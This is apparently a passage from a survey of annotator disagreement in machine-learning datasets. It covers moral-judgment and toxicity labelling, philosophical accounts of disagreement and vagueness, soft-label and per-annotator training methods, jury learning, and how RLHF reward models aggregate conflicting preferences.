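Several explanations for the low agreement remain. The annotators may have applied different standards, weighing loyalty and harm differently. They may have wavered over close calls, as people did in the kidney studies, but nobody tested this by asking them the same question twice in the same form. The question about what to do is also less precise, because "benefits this person" specifies the standard to apply and "should" does not. Even careful people can make more mistakes on a harder question, so the low agreement doesn't prove that the question about what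 to do has no correct answer.

Three annotators are very few, and a different three might have had higher or lower agreement. But all three pairs had similarly low agreement on what to do (Cohen's kappa between 0.30 and 0.38), so the gap doesn't come from one eccentric annotator.

### Looking for a pattern in moral disagreement

If people disagree because they hold different standards, a person's answers to some questions should help predict their answers to others. Lourie and colleagues looked for this pattern by asking 1,000 people to choose the less ethical action in each of the same 20 pairs. A statistical model that placed people along a few moral dimensions explained little of the variation.

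That result is weaker than it looks, partly because the researchers compared their model with one that reproduces every participant's answers exactly. Twenty questions with two answers each allow more than a million combinations, so nearly every participant could have a unique set, and no model with a few dimensions could come close to reproducing them all. The pairs also joined unrelated actions, such as being hurt by a friend's abortion and making a roommate pay for food, which makes it hard to apply any standard.

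*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) found more systematic disagreement in a related task. Twenty-three trained annotators marked which moral values a tweet expressed, such as care, fairness or loyalty, with at least three annotators per tweet. Agreement was low to moderate. A language model that did not use annotators' identities predicted individual labels with an average F1 of 62.6 out of 100, while one that learned each annotator's labelling patterns reached 72.8.

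The annotators therefore differed systematically, but some of the differences may have little to do with moral outlook. A simpler version of the model learned only how readily each annotator used each label, and this accounted for about two fifths of the improvement. Different annotators also saw different sets of tweets, so the model may partly have learned which topics each person worked on. Recognising a value in someone else's tweet is also a different task from judging whether an action is wrong.

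### The same verdict on different grounds

People can also agree on a verdict without sharing a standard. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked annotators and language models to give a verdict and a reason for each of 500 items selected from ETHICS. Three annotators from a pool of five labelled each item. Their verdicts agreed well (kappa = 0.755), as expected on a benchmark of clear cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88% to 89% of the time.

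The annotators and models agreed less on the reasons. In one item, someone asks a driver whether they are supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse, but two annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. On items about excuses, the three leading models gave "morally wrong" as the reason 57% of the time, and the annotators' most common reason was "irrelevant", at 38%.

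Machidon and colleagues conclude that a model can agree with people's verdicts without sharing their moral grounds. But the annotators differed from one another almost as much as they differed from the models, as measured by the overlap in the principles they chose. For some items, they could select several principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, from a list of ten. The researchers calculated the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of principles in both by the number in either. On everyday wrongdoing, it averaged 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. On excuses, the averages were 0.27 and 0.24, respectively.

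These figures are rough because they come from only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background. The reasons that models give may also not be what produced their answers. Still, different reasons for the same verdict can lead to different verdicts in another case. If the driver had said, "No because I borrowed this car," the excuse would still be irrelevant to the toll, but anyone who had objected only to the theft would no longer have a reason to reject it.

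## Does disagreement show that there is no single correct answer?

The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus observed that people disagree about what is good or bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) opens with this argument, and some research on annotation relies on a similar one. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from findings on many tasks that there is often no ground truth. This may be because the task is underspecified, or because reasonable people who fully understand it still have different opinions. These are different problems, but people use "ill-defined" for both and for at least two others.

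### Four meanings of "ill-defined"

- The question is incomplete. It has no answer until someone adds a rule or some context. The entailment item about Jahangir is an example, because the instructions didn't say whether to assume that both sentences are about the same prime minister.
- The answer is relative to a person or community. "You're being ridiculous" may be offensive by one annotator's standards and harmless by another's, with no further fact about whether it is offensive in itself.
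- The term is vague. "Half of Americans" fits 50% and doesn't fit 30%, but there may be no fact about whether it fits 48%. Annotators who had to compare "nearly half" with "half" in the item about gun control ran into this problem.
- An answer exists but is hard to know. Moral realists, who think that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone believes, could say this about the author who kept quiet about a friend's affair. On this view, one side of that divided vote may simply be wrong.

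Strictly speaking, a question of the fourth kind is well defined. The labels can look the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. A rule completes an incomplete question, naming a community settles whose standard applies, and an agreed cutoff makes a vague term precise. More evidence or thought helps only if the question already has an answer.

Even Plank's example of a clear question, whether an image contains a bird, can be incomplete. In a paper on image-label disagreements in the 2024 *Proceedings of NLPerspectives*, Alicia Parrish and three colleagues at Google note that people can disagree about whether "bird" applies to a picture of a bird. Adding a line to the instructions saying whether pictures of birds count would settle this.

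### Testing the inference

Careful annotators can disagree about an item even if it has a correct label, so their disagreement alone does not show that it has none. Friends splitting a restaurant bill can disagree about the arithmetic, and historians can disagree about who wrote an unsigned pamphlet, even though both questions have correct answers.

A better argument considers only disagreement that would survive good conditions:

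1. Annotators disagree about an item.
2. They would still disagree if they all paid attention, knew the relevant facts, understood the wording in the same way and thought the matter over.
3. The best explanation for such a disagreement is that there is no single fact for them to get right.
4. So the item probably has no single correct label.

Philosophers call disagreement that would persist under ideal conditions "radical". It is hard to demonstrate, and no experiment described so far met all four conditions on any of the three tasks. The kidney studies came closest, since most participants gave the same answer when they faced the same choice again. But participants didn't hear one another's reasons, which might have changed some of their answers.

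The way a disagreement ends can also be evidence about whether the item had a single correct label. If annotators agree after a second look, someone had probably made a mistake. If they agree after learning new facts, there may well have been a correct answer all along. But if they agree only after someone rewords the item, the original question was probably incomplete and may have had no single correct label. An item can therefore be ill-defined even though premise 2 is false.

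For textual entailment, premise 2 is the weakest, because clearer wording removed most of the disagreement over Liu and colleagues' ambiguous pairs. Premise 3 is unusually strong, because under the working definition, whether one sentence follows from another depends on what people would typically infer. If competent readers still disagree once everything is clear, it is hard to see what fact one side could have missed.

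Premise 2 is also the weakest for toxicity, but for a different reason. Annotators seldom get a clear question, and most of the disagreement went away when Röttger and colleagues gave them a detailed rule to apply. Premise 3 is also weak, because prejudice can persist despite a good deal of attention and reflection.

For moral judgment, the kidney studies give premise 2 some support. Premise 3 is the weakest, because philosophers dispute whether lasting disagreement is evidence against moral facts at all.

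### Mackie's argument from relativity

In 1977 the philosopher John Mackie argued that there are no objective moral values, partly because moral codes vary so much between societies, periods and social groups. He didn't think disagreement alone was enough to show this, since scientists disagree too. But he attributed scientific disagreement to speculation from inadequate evidence. He thought moral codes were easier to explain as reflections of "ways of life" than as mostly distorted perceptions of objective values. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round.

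A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) puts the argument in three steps: there is a great deal of moral disagreement, the best explanation is that there are no objective moral facts, and so we have good reason to believe there are none. Mackie's explanation is that people approve of monogamy, for example, because they practise it. This doesn't rely on moral facts, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it doesn't support the second step either, because it could be true whether or not monogamy is objectively right.

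To close the gap, Mackie's defenders need a premise linking truth to agreement. David Wiggins supplied one in 1987: if something is true, it will "under favourable circumstances command convergence". Realists could reply that moral facts are beyond our reach, but few want to. Most argue that circumstances have not been favourable:

- People who disagree about the death penalty often disagree about its effects, which is a factual question.
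- Self-interest leads people to resist moral views that condemn their own behaviour.
- Derek Parfit thought it too early to give up on agreement, because people have pursued moral reasoning independently of religion for only a short time.

These replies are stronger for annotation, because a crowd worker going through a batch of items is much further from ideal conditions than a philosopher who has spent years on one question.

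Realists can also concede part of the argument. Enoch notes in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that realism is only the view that some moral truths are objective, not that all are. A realist could accept that the question about the friend's affair has no answer and still insist that slavery was wrong. Some realists attribute the lack of an answer in such cases to vagueness. Critics reply that the most bitterly disputed moral questions mostly don't look vague, and that competent people who noticed that a question was vague would presumably not hold confident opinions about it.

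Mackie's argument may also undermine itself. Philosophers have disagreed about its premises for decades. If lasting disagreement among experts meant that there was no fact of the matter, there would be no fact about whether the argument works.

Disagreement may show only that we don't know the correct answer, but that would still be a problem for gold labels. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that a belief isn't knowledge if somebody denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are wrong than that you are. Suppose the majority was right not to blame the author who kept quiet about the affair. A developer who adopts the majority's verdict still has little reason to think it correct, because the vote was eight to seven. McGrath's principle is disputed. Some philosophers think that people may keep their view when an equally capable person disagrees, but this doesn't help a developer who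 has only counted votes and has no considered view to keep.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Suppose that Olivia thinks Matisse a better painter than Picasso and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, uses this example to ask whether two people can disagree without either being at fault. He defines a faultless disagreement as one in which A believes a proposition p, B believes that p is false, and neither has made a mistake. A short proof seems to show that this is impossible:

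1. If p is true, B believes something untrue.
2. If p is not true, A believes something untrue.
3. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
4. So either A or B has made a mistake.

A realist accepts the proof and says that Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Another response is that they don't disagree, because "Matisse is better" just means "I prefer Matisse", and each woman is right about herself. Kölbel thinks this distorts what people mean. Someone who judged on Monday that Matisse was better may decide by Wednesday that this judgment was false. It's still true that they preferred Matisse on Monday, so the judgment can't have been only a report of that preference.

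Kölbel himself solves this by changing step 3. On his view, the same proposition can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's, and making a mistake means believing something that is untrue from *one's own* perspective. Olivia and Felicity then contradict each other, but both can be right.

The wording of annotation instructions affects which account applies. When Röttger and colleagues asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", one person's "yes" and another's "no" could both be correct, so there was no disagreement for a vote to settle. If the question is "Is this post hateful?", the two answers contradict each other, and anyone who thinks that neither person is wrong needs something like Kölbel's account.

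This kind of relativism still allows for errors. In another of Kölbel's examples, someone who has forgotten what an actress looked like can misjudge, by his own standards, whether she was prettier than Grace Kelly. An annotator who misses a "not" makes the same kind of mistake.

Kölbel doesn't think that people can disagree faultlessly about everything. We learn which topics allow it when we learn to talk about them. If you correctly believe that there are 25 chairs in the room, nobody else can correctly deny it, but a teacher will let a child call chocolate ice cream delicious even if the teacher dislikes it. Toxicity seems to be a mixed case. Many people accept that others have a different tolerance for swearing, but when they argue about whether a post is racist, they usually think the other side is mistaken. They could be wrong to treat the two questions differently.

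### A boundary that nobody can find

A man who is 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. On one view, there is no fact of the matter about such borderline cases, and no measurement or analysis of the word "tall" could settle them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness traces this view to Charles Sanders Peirce.

Timothy Williamson holds that if you keep removing grains from a heap of sand, there is one grain whose removal turns the heap into a non-heap, but we can never know which. This position, called epistemicism, preserves ordinary logic's principle that every statement is either true or false. He treats vagueness as "unavoidable ignorance". On this view, if "toxic" is merely vague, a comment that divides annotators evenly is still either toxic or not.

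Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says that epistemicists must give a reason to believe that these sharp boundaries exist and explain why we can't find them. He grants that doing both well would make the view very competitive, because the rival theories are technically awkward.

Williamson (1997), in *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, argues that we don't know where a vague word's boundary lies because knowledge needs a margin for error. Someone who correctly guesses the size of a stadium crowd still doesn't know the number, because they would have made the same guess if one more person had been there. Similarly, a small change in how people use "heap" would shift its boundary, and nobody would notice.

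It is hard to see how everyday usage could fix an exact boundary. One problem, raised in lecture notes from NYU, is that usage might favour neither side. Williamson answers that statements are false by default. If usage supported calling a comment toxic exactly as much as it supported denying it, the statement that the comment is toxic would be false.

Epistemicism directly challenges premise 3, because it implies that people could disagree forever about a borderline case that has a correct answer. But it doesn't support majority voting, because if nobody can know where the boundary lies, five annotators can't find it by voting. Whether the boundary is hidden or doesn't exist, a developer who needs a cutoff has to choose one. Adding a "borderline" label wouldn't solve this, since it is also unclear where borderline cases begin.

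### Seven myths about annotation

Within machine learning, Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made one of the best-known attacks on the single correct label. They list seven "myths":

- Every item has one correct interpretation.
- Disagreement is bad.
- Detailed guidelines help.
- One annotator per item is enough.
- Experts are better annotators.
- All items are equally good examples.
- Labels stay valid forever.

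Most of Aroyo and Welty's evidence comes from medical sentences. In one, kidney patients given gadolinium agents show signs of a particular disease. Some annotators labeled this relation a cause and others a side effect, and neither experts nor laypeople could reliably tell the two relations apart in a sentence. Aroyo and Welty conclude that the sentence has no one true interpretation. This is a reasonable conclusion about the sentence's meaning, since a distinction that competent readers can't detect is probably not part of it.

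The gadolinium example doesn't support Aroyo and Welty's much broader claim that outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative". Whether gadolinium causes the disease doesn't depend on how anyone reads the sentence. Another example is a sentence about the physician who first identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts labelled the relationship as causal because they knew that haemophilia causes the joint disease. Aroyo and Welty prefer the crowd's more literal reading and say that the experts saw relations "where none were expressed". This criticism assumes that there is a correct answer about what the sentence expresses.

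Their objection to detailed guidelines is more persuasive, because a rule can produce agreement on a label that many readers would reject. In one annotation project, the guidelines required annotators to treat geographic relations as static. The sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" therefore counted as placing her in the capital, though one clear reading is that she had left.

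Mathieu Valette, in the same *Proceedings of NLPerspectives*, notes that only the first of the seven myths is about truth and the others are about method. A project could need more annotators and simpler guidelines even if every item had one correct label. Valette also complains that this line of research "mistakes sincerity for truth", and likens its relativism to post-truth politics. The comparison is strained, since, as Valette admits, these researchers don't offer alternative scientific facts. But the distinction between sincerity and truth is useful, because a sincere answer is normally enough for "Do you feel this is hateful?", while an annotator can be sincere about whether one sentence follows from another and still be wrong.

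Plank makes a more limited claim. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Her term, human label variation, covers ambiguous items, uncertain annotators, genuine disagreement and questions with several correct answers. But an unsure annotator may choose a plausible label that is wrong, so a dataset could show a lot of variation even if each item had one correct label.

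### Reasons for keeping a single label

Perspectivism is the position that datasets and models should preserve individual annotators' labels. The organisers of the workshop that published Valette's paper say that on subjective tasks, several points of view "may be equally valid". Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) go further in their literature review of research from 2020 to 2025, calling the usual idea of ground truth a "positivistic fallacy".

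One reason to keep a single label is that a task may need one, as when a moderator has to remove a post or leave it up. Fleisig and colleagues accept that a system can give everyone the same output while people still disagree, much as a society can find fair terms of cooperation without unanimity.

A consensus can also be the target itself. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski gives the example of LIBOR, an interest rate calculated by averaging banks' estimates. It wasn't a true market rate, but traders still tried to predict it, and their predictions could be right or wrong. The risk is that people will mistake such a consensus for something else. Kucharski describes a Reddit comment, "Good because I've been waiting since September!", to which five annotators each gave a different set of emotions. The dataset kept only emotions that at least two people chose,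 so its "ground truth" was "approval", which three of the five didn't choose.

The other reason is that some labels are mistaken. Fleisig and colleagues think it would be unreasonable to use annotators without medical training for medical questions, but that every member of a community should have a say in its norms. They place tasks on a spectrum from "expert-driven" to "democratic" and want developers to state which approach they chose. Who should annotate is one of several questions they think perspectivists have left open. They also warn that a model adapted to each user's views could reinforce misinformation the user already believes, so personalisation doesn't remove the need to judge between views.

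### Does perspectivism give prejudice equal standing?

If every label is a legitimate perspective, the labels of people who see nothing wrong with racist posts seem legitimate too. Perspectivists can reply in several ways.

They can say that recording a view doesn't endorse it. Researchers need the low ratings to find out who gives them and why, and deleting the ratings would hide the prejudice without changing anybody's mind. This is a good reason to keep the labels in a dataset, but it doesn't establish how much weight developers should give them in a system that removes posts.

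Perspectivists can also reply that majority votes don't protect against prejudice. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "bias", distance from the average label and prejudice against a group. Someone from the targeted community may be the only annotator who recognises an insult. That person is biased in the first sense, even though the average label may reflect prejudice. This is a strong argument against automatically trusting the majority, but it hardly supports treating all labels as equally valid, because it depends on the lone annotator being right about the insult.

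The most convincing reply is to limit which labels count as acceptable. An image of a painted bird could reasonably be labeled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat", and Fleisig and colleagues want developers to state similar limits for contested terms such as "toxicity". A developer could then keep the disagreement about swearing and exclude labels that treat racist abuse as harmless. Perspectivists who accept such limits can no longer hold that every sincere label is equally valid, and they need to explain why the excluded labels are wrong without appealing to how many people chose them.

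## Training models on labels that disagree

Keeping annotators' individual labels is of little use unless a model can learn from them. Training adjusts a classifier in small steps that reduce a number called the loss, and the usual choice of loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. It compares the target share of each label, p, with the probability that the model gives that label, q:

loss = −(p₁ log₂ q₁ + p₂ log₂ q₂ + …)

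If six annotators call a comment toxic and four call it clean, a majority vote sets the model's target probability of "toxic" at 100%, while a soft label sets it at 60%.

| Probability the model gives "toxic" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.42 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2.67 |

When 60% of annotators choose a label, training on the majority label pushes the model's predicted probability for that label toward 100%, because the loss keeps falling as the probability rises. If the model is trained on the soft label of 60% instead, the loss is lowest at 60% and increases as the model becomes more confident than that.

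A real model has to treat similar comments alike, so it can't fit each one separately. If it is trained on many similar comments that 60% of people find toxic, and each gold label is the majority vote of a panel of five, about 68% of the labels will be "toxic" and the model will predict "toxic" with a probability near 68%. Larger panels would push that probability closer to 100%, so more reliable gold labels would make the model worse at predicting what share of people find a comment toxic.

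### Soft labels

Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues tested soft labels on three tasks in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (2020). The method calculates the share of annotators who chose each label for an item, then trains the model with cross-entropy against those shares. In one example, 33 people labelled a photograph of a deer as "dog", 13 as "deer" and four as "horse". Training on the majority label would teach the model that the deer is a dog, while the soft label gives "deer" a weight of 26%.

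The table shows how often models trained in different ways gave the datasets' existing gold labels, which did not come from these annotators' votes.

| Task | Trained on majority vote | Trained on soft labels | Trained on existing gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in tweets | 77.9% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| Type of scene in a photograph | 80.4% | 84.9% | 97.2% |
| Object in a small photograph | 65.7% | 66.6% | 65.2% |

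Soft labels beat the vote on all three tasks, but they beat the existing gold labels only on the last, which had about 51 good labels per picture. The other two had five or fewer per item. *Learning from Disagreement*, a later survey by Uma et al. (2021), also found that soft labels did better than gold labels where each item had many careful judgments, and that otherwise a combination of the two generally gave the most accurate models.

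Part of the gain depends on how the counts are converted to shares. For the first two tasks, Uma and colleagues used the softmax function, which replaces each count n with eⁿ before dividing by the total. With three possible labels, a 3–2–0 split becomes about 71%, 26% and a few percent for the label nobody chose. Giving that label a share helps when panels are small, because in 11% of the items in those two datasets no annotator had chosen the gold label. With a hundred annotators, though, softmax would turn a 60/40 split into practically 100/0 and give almost the same result as a majority vote. Dividing the raw counts by the total gave smaller gains on the first two tasks (79.0% and 83.5%), and on the scenes it did no better than labels from the Dawid–Skene model.

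Soft labels can evidently improve a model even on tasks that mostly have right answers, where the disagreement is largely error. An improvement on toxicity would therefore not show that toxicity has several correct labels.

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison on tasks closer to toxicity, moral judgment and entailment. It tests 14 training methods on six datasets, including hate speech about Brexit, ChaosNLI and the moral sentiments expressed in online posts. Two of the simplest methods, soft labels and repeated labelling, did best. Repeated labelling makes a separate training example of every annotator's label, so a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic appears ten times, six times as "toxic" and four times as "clean". Averaged over those ten examples, the loss is the same as for the soft label.

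Each of the two methods beat majority-vote training in 68 of 78 comparisons. The comparisons overlap considerably because the same trained model is scored on several measures. Soft-label training lost the other ten, eight of them on measures that count only the majority label as correct, which is the label the majority-vote model was trained on.

Repeated labelling makes the ChaosNLI training data a hundred times larger. With an eight-billion-parameter language model, it performed better on ChaosNLI than soft labels, even when the model was trained on the soft labels for equally long. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect that a large model benefits from training on one label at a time, but they didn't test this.

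One of the losing methods trains the model to match only whichever of an item's labels it already gives the highest probability, as if any annotator's answer would do. On ChaosNLI and a dataset of misogyny in Arabic, this did worse than training on the majority vote.

Soft labels also preserve annotators' mistakes, so a model trained on them learns to predict some disagreement even where everyone agrees. And they don't distinguish between people who firmly disagree and people who are all unsure.

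### One output per annotator

Predicting each annotator's labels separately keeps that information. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that votes can also make labels inconsistent. If one panel finds a phrase hateful and another panel doesn't, two posts containing the same phrase get opposite gold labels, even though every annotator applied a steady standard. Their model works like this:

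1. A shared language model, BERT, turns a post into a list of numbers.
2. A separate output layer for each annotator turns that list into the probability that this person would call the post hateful.
3. During training, the loss for a post counts only the annotators who labelled it. It corrects their output layers and the shared model.
4. For a new post, every annotator's output casts a vote.

They tried this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. At predicting the majority label, the model had an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on the majority votes. The gain came from fewer false alarms, as 59% of the posts it flagged were hateful by majority vote, compared with 50% for the other model. But it caught 60% of the hateful posts, while the other model caught 69%.

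Sharing the language model was essential. Eighteen entirely separate models scored only 53.5 because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a model on. The separate models also took 158 minutes to train instead of 22.

If a share s of the predicted votes are "hateful", their variance is s(1 − s), which runs from 0 when they are all the same to 0.25 when they split evenly. This variance averaged 0.05 when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.17 when it didn't. The variance also tracked the annotators' actual disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's confidence. A platform could send posts with a high variance to human moderators.

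Results were much weaker on a second dataset, Reddit comments labeled for six emotions. The model scored higher than a model trained on majority votes for two emotions and lower for four. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, it scored higher for four and lower for two, but the scores overlapped heavily in both comparisons. Some annotators had never seen an example of a particular emotion, so their output layers had no examples of it to learn from.

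This problem is worse in most crowdsourced datasets. A model with one output layer per annotator would need 17,280 of them for Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, and most would be trained on about 20 labels. Grouping annotators who label alike would reduce the number of layers but lose some of the differences between annotators.

### Choosing a jury

A model can learn from 20 labels per person if it also uses labels from similar people, as a film-recommendation service does. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built such a model in *Jury Learning*, using Kumar and colleagues' data. It combines representations of the comment, the annotator and each group the annotator belongs to, and predicts the rating that the annotator would give.

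The developer then decides whose ratings count by specifying the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men, with four of the twelve Black. The system draws many juries that fit this description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages. The system can also report how many of the juries would have decided differently and find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

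On the 0-to-4 toxicity scale, jury learning's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everyone. A version given the annotators' groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling individuals. The standard classifier was also less accurate for Black annotators (off by 1.12) than for white ones (0.87), and jury learning nearly closed that gap (0.65 and 0.60).

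Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities to see what juries they would choose, and analysed the juries of 16. The share of non-white people was 2.9 times as high on these juries as in the training data, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of these differences may not be due to who was on the jury, because the two systems also differ in how accurately they predict anyone's rating.

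Jury learning requires a developer to state whose judgments count, but it doesn't tell them how to choose. A majority vote leaves that choice to whoever happened to sign up as an annotator. With jury learning, someone who wants a particular verdict can keep changing the jury's makeup until they get it, and the tool that finds the smallest change needed to reverse a verdict would help them. The jurors' votes are predicted, so the jurors never see the comment or hear each other's arguments. They therefore can't change their minds through discussion, as annotators sometimes did in Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment.

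### The views of the people a comment is about

One defensible way to label a comment that insults a particular group is to use ratings from members of that group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein automated this approach in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023). One language model predicts which group a comment targets. Another takes the comment and a short description of an annotator, such as "politically independent, is a parent, and thinks religion is very important", and predicts that person's rating. The system then uses the predicted ratings of annotators who belong to the targeted group.

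The model's predictions of the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that saw only the text. For individual annotators from all groups, the error fell from 0.88 to 0.69. A platform could use the predictions to flag comments for human review when most people would find them acceptable but the targeted group would not.

The system can use the right people's judgments only if it identifies which groups a comment targets. In a hand-checked sample of 100 comments, it identified exactly the right groups for 58 and was completely wrong for 19.

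It also requires fairly personal information. Asking about sexual orientation or gender identity makes it harder to recruit annotators, and members of persecuted groups may not be safe identifying themselves. *When the Majority is Wrong* reports that three questions (race, use of social media and whether toxic posts are a problem) predicted ratings as accurately as the full set of demographic questions. The question about toxic posts, which asks for an opinion, was the most useful single question. This fits Sap and colleagues' finding that beliefs predict ratings better than identity does.

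Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, need only the annotators' group. Their model has one module for each group of annotators and one for each targeted group, and adds their outputs. With 20 groups on each side it would need 40 modules, where a separate module for every pairing would mean 400. A developer then sets a weight π(a, t) for how much the view of group a counts when a comment is about group t:

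score = Σₐ π(a, t) × (predicted probability that group a says "toxic")

Suppose the model predicts that 70% of Black annotators and 40% of annotators in each of the Asian, Latino and white groups would call a comment about Black people toxic. Weighting the four groups equally gives a score of 0.475, and the comment stays up. If only the targeted group counts, the score is 0.70 and the comment comes down. The weights don't affect training, so a platform can change its policy without training a new model.

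Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to the targeted group in their tests. On a hate-speech dataset with four racial groups, their model had an average F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a method based on Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's. When the models also had to predict the target, the scores were 0.59 and 0.49. Reducing each group's labels to a single label before training slightly lowered the score of Gupta and colleagues' model, so disagreement within groups also carried some information.

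### Demographics or individuals

These successes seem to conflict with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographics hardly help predict the labels of new annotators. Part of the explanation is that the tests included annotators whose other labels were in the training data. Fewer than 9% of the profiles in *When the Majority is Wrong* fitted more than one annotator, so a model could use a profile to identify one of these annotators.

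Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, offer another explanation, which is that the model in Orlikowski and colleagues' 2023 study had separate layers for individual annotators and too few labels to train them. Zhang and Çöltekin's model has no such layers and learns a representation of each annotator's whole combination of traits. Training moves two annotators' representations closer together when the annotators give a comment the same label and further apart when they don't. The model's F1 for individual labels was 0.725 on hate speech, compared with 0.608 for a model with one output per annotator. On a subset of Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, the scores were 0.645 and 0.543.

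But this comparison can't show that the traits matter in themselves. Zhang and Çöltekin held out comments for testing, but not annotators. Judging by their counts, all but one of the 2,263 annotators in the hate-speech test had also been in training, as had about two thirds of those in the toxicity test. Only one of the other models was given the annotators' identities without their traits. It had one output per annotator, and may well have done worse because there were few labels per person. That doesn't explain the 2025 null result, which came from a single language model without such layers, tested on annotators who were not in its training data.

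The value of demographics also varies with the task. Xu and colleagues built a model that makes each prediction using two or three specialised subnetworks, chosen according to the text, the annotator and the annotator's traits. On toxicity, it outperformed every model it was compared with in every demographic group. On the chatbot conversations in DICES, where demographics predict ratings only weakly, it did worse than an ordinary language model.

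A record of who gave which label is worth keeping if the same annotators will continue working on a project. Orlikowski and colleagues found that such a record brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one on texts that divided people, but changed little on texts that most people agreed about. For new users, a handful of their own ratings would probably be more useful than a few demographic facts.

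Records of which annotator gave each label are the most sensitive form of this data, since the labels alone can reveal a person's views on race or religion. They also cost more to collect, because each annotator has to label many items. Soft-label training, which teaches a model to predict the share of annotators who would choose each label, doesn't require paying for several labels per item. A model trained on 1,000 similar comments, each labelled by one random annotator, is pushed towards the same shares as a model trained on 100 comments with ten labels each. Developers need many labels per item mainly to check whether the model's predicted shares are right.

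### One scale of quality

Developers also train chatbots on judgments from people who disagree. After a language model has learned to predict text, they commonly show annotators pairs of replies to the same request and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, which scores any reply, and then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

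The standard reward model assumes that every reply x has a single quality u(x), and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two:

P(A preferred to B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

If 60% of people prefer A, the gap is about 0.41. The model treats the other 40% as people who misjudged a close call. But two groups with opposite and completely firm preferences, split 60 to 40, would produce the same gap and the same soft label.

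Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they had. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise college applicants. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poor students pay for college in the United States, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. Most students benefit slightly from the shorter answers, but those who needed the money lose a great deal.

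### What the reward model maximises

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on the preferences of annotators who disagree ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a chatbot's three possible replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. B beats the other replies 70% of the time on average and A does so 60% of the time, so the model scores B highest even though most annotators prefer A.

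- A beats B with 60% of people and C with 60%, an average of 0.6.
- B beats A with 40% and C with everyone, an average of 0.7.
- C beats A with 40% and B with nobody, an average of 0.2.

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. (The theorem's own formula also counts each reply as a tie with itself, which changes the averages but not the order.)

The reason lies in the training. The loss is lowest when each reply's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher average win rate, so the scores have to follow the averages, even if that gets individual pairs wrong. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores give these predictions:

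| Comparison | People who prefer the first reply | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Without C, annotators choose only between A and B. A wins with 60%, so the order reverses, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The ranking depended on C, which nobody put first, and the developer decides which replies annotators compare.

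B is a defensible winner, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people put A last. If the majority only slightly prefers A and the minority strongly dislikes it, B does more good overall. But the reward model doesn't account for how strongly anyone feels, because each comparison records only which reply a person preferred. B would still win with the same rankings if the majority cared far more than the minority.

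The method also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to rank the replies A, C, B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A, the reply they wanted, would win with 0.6.

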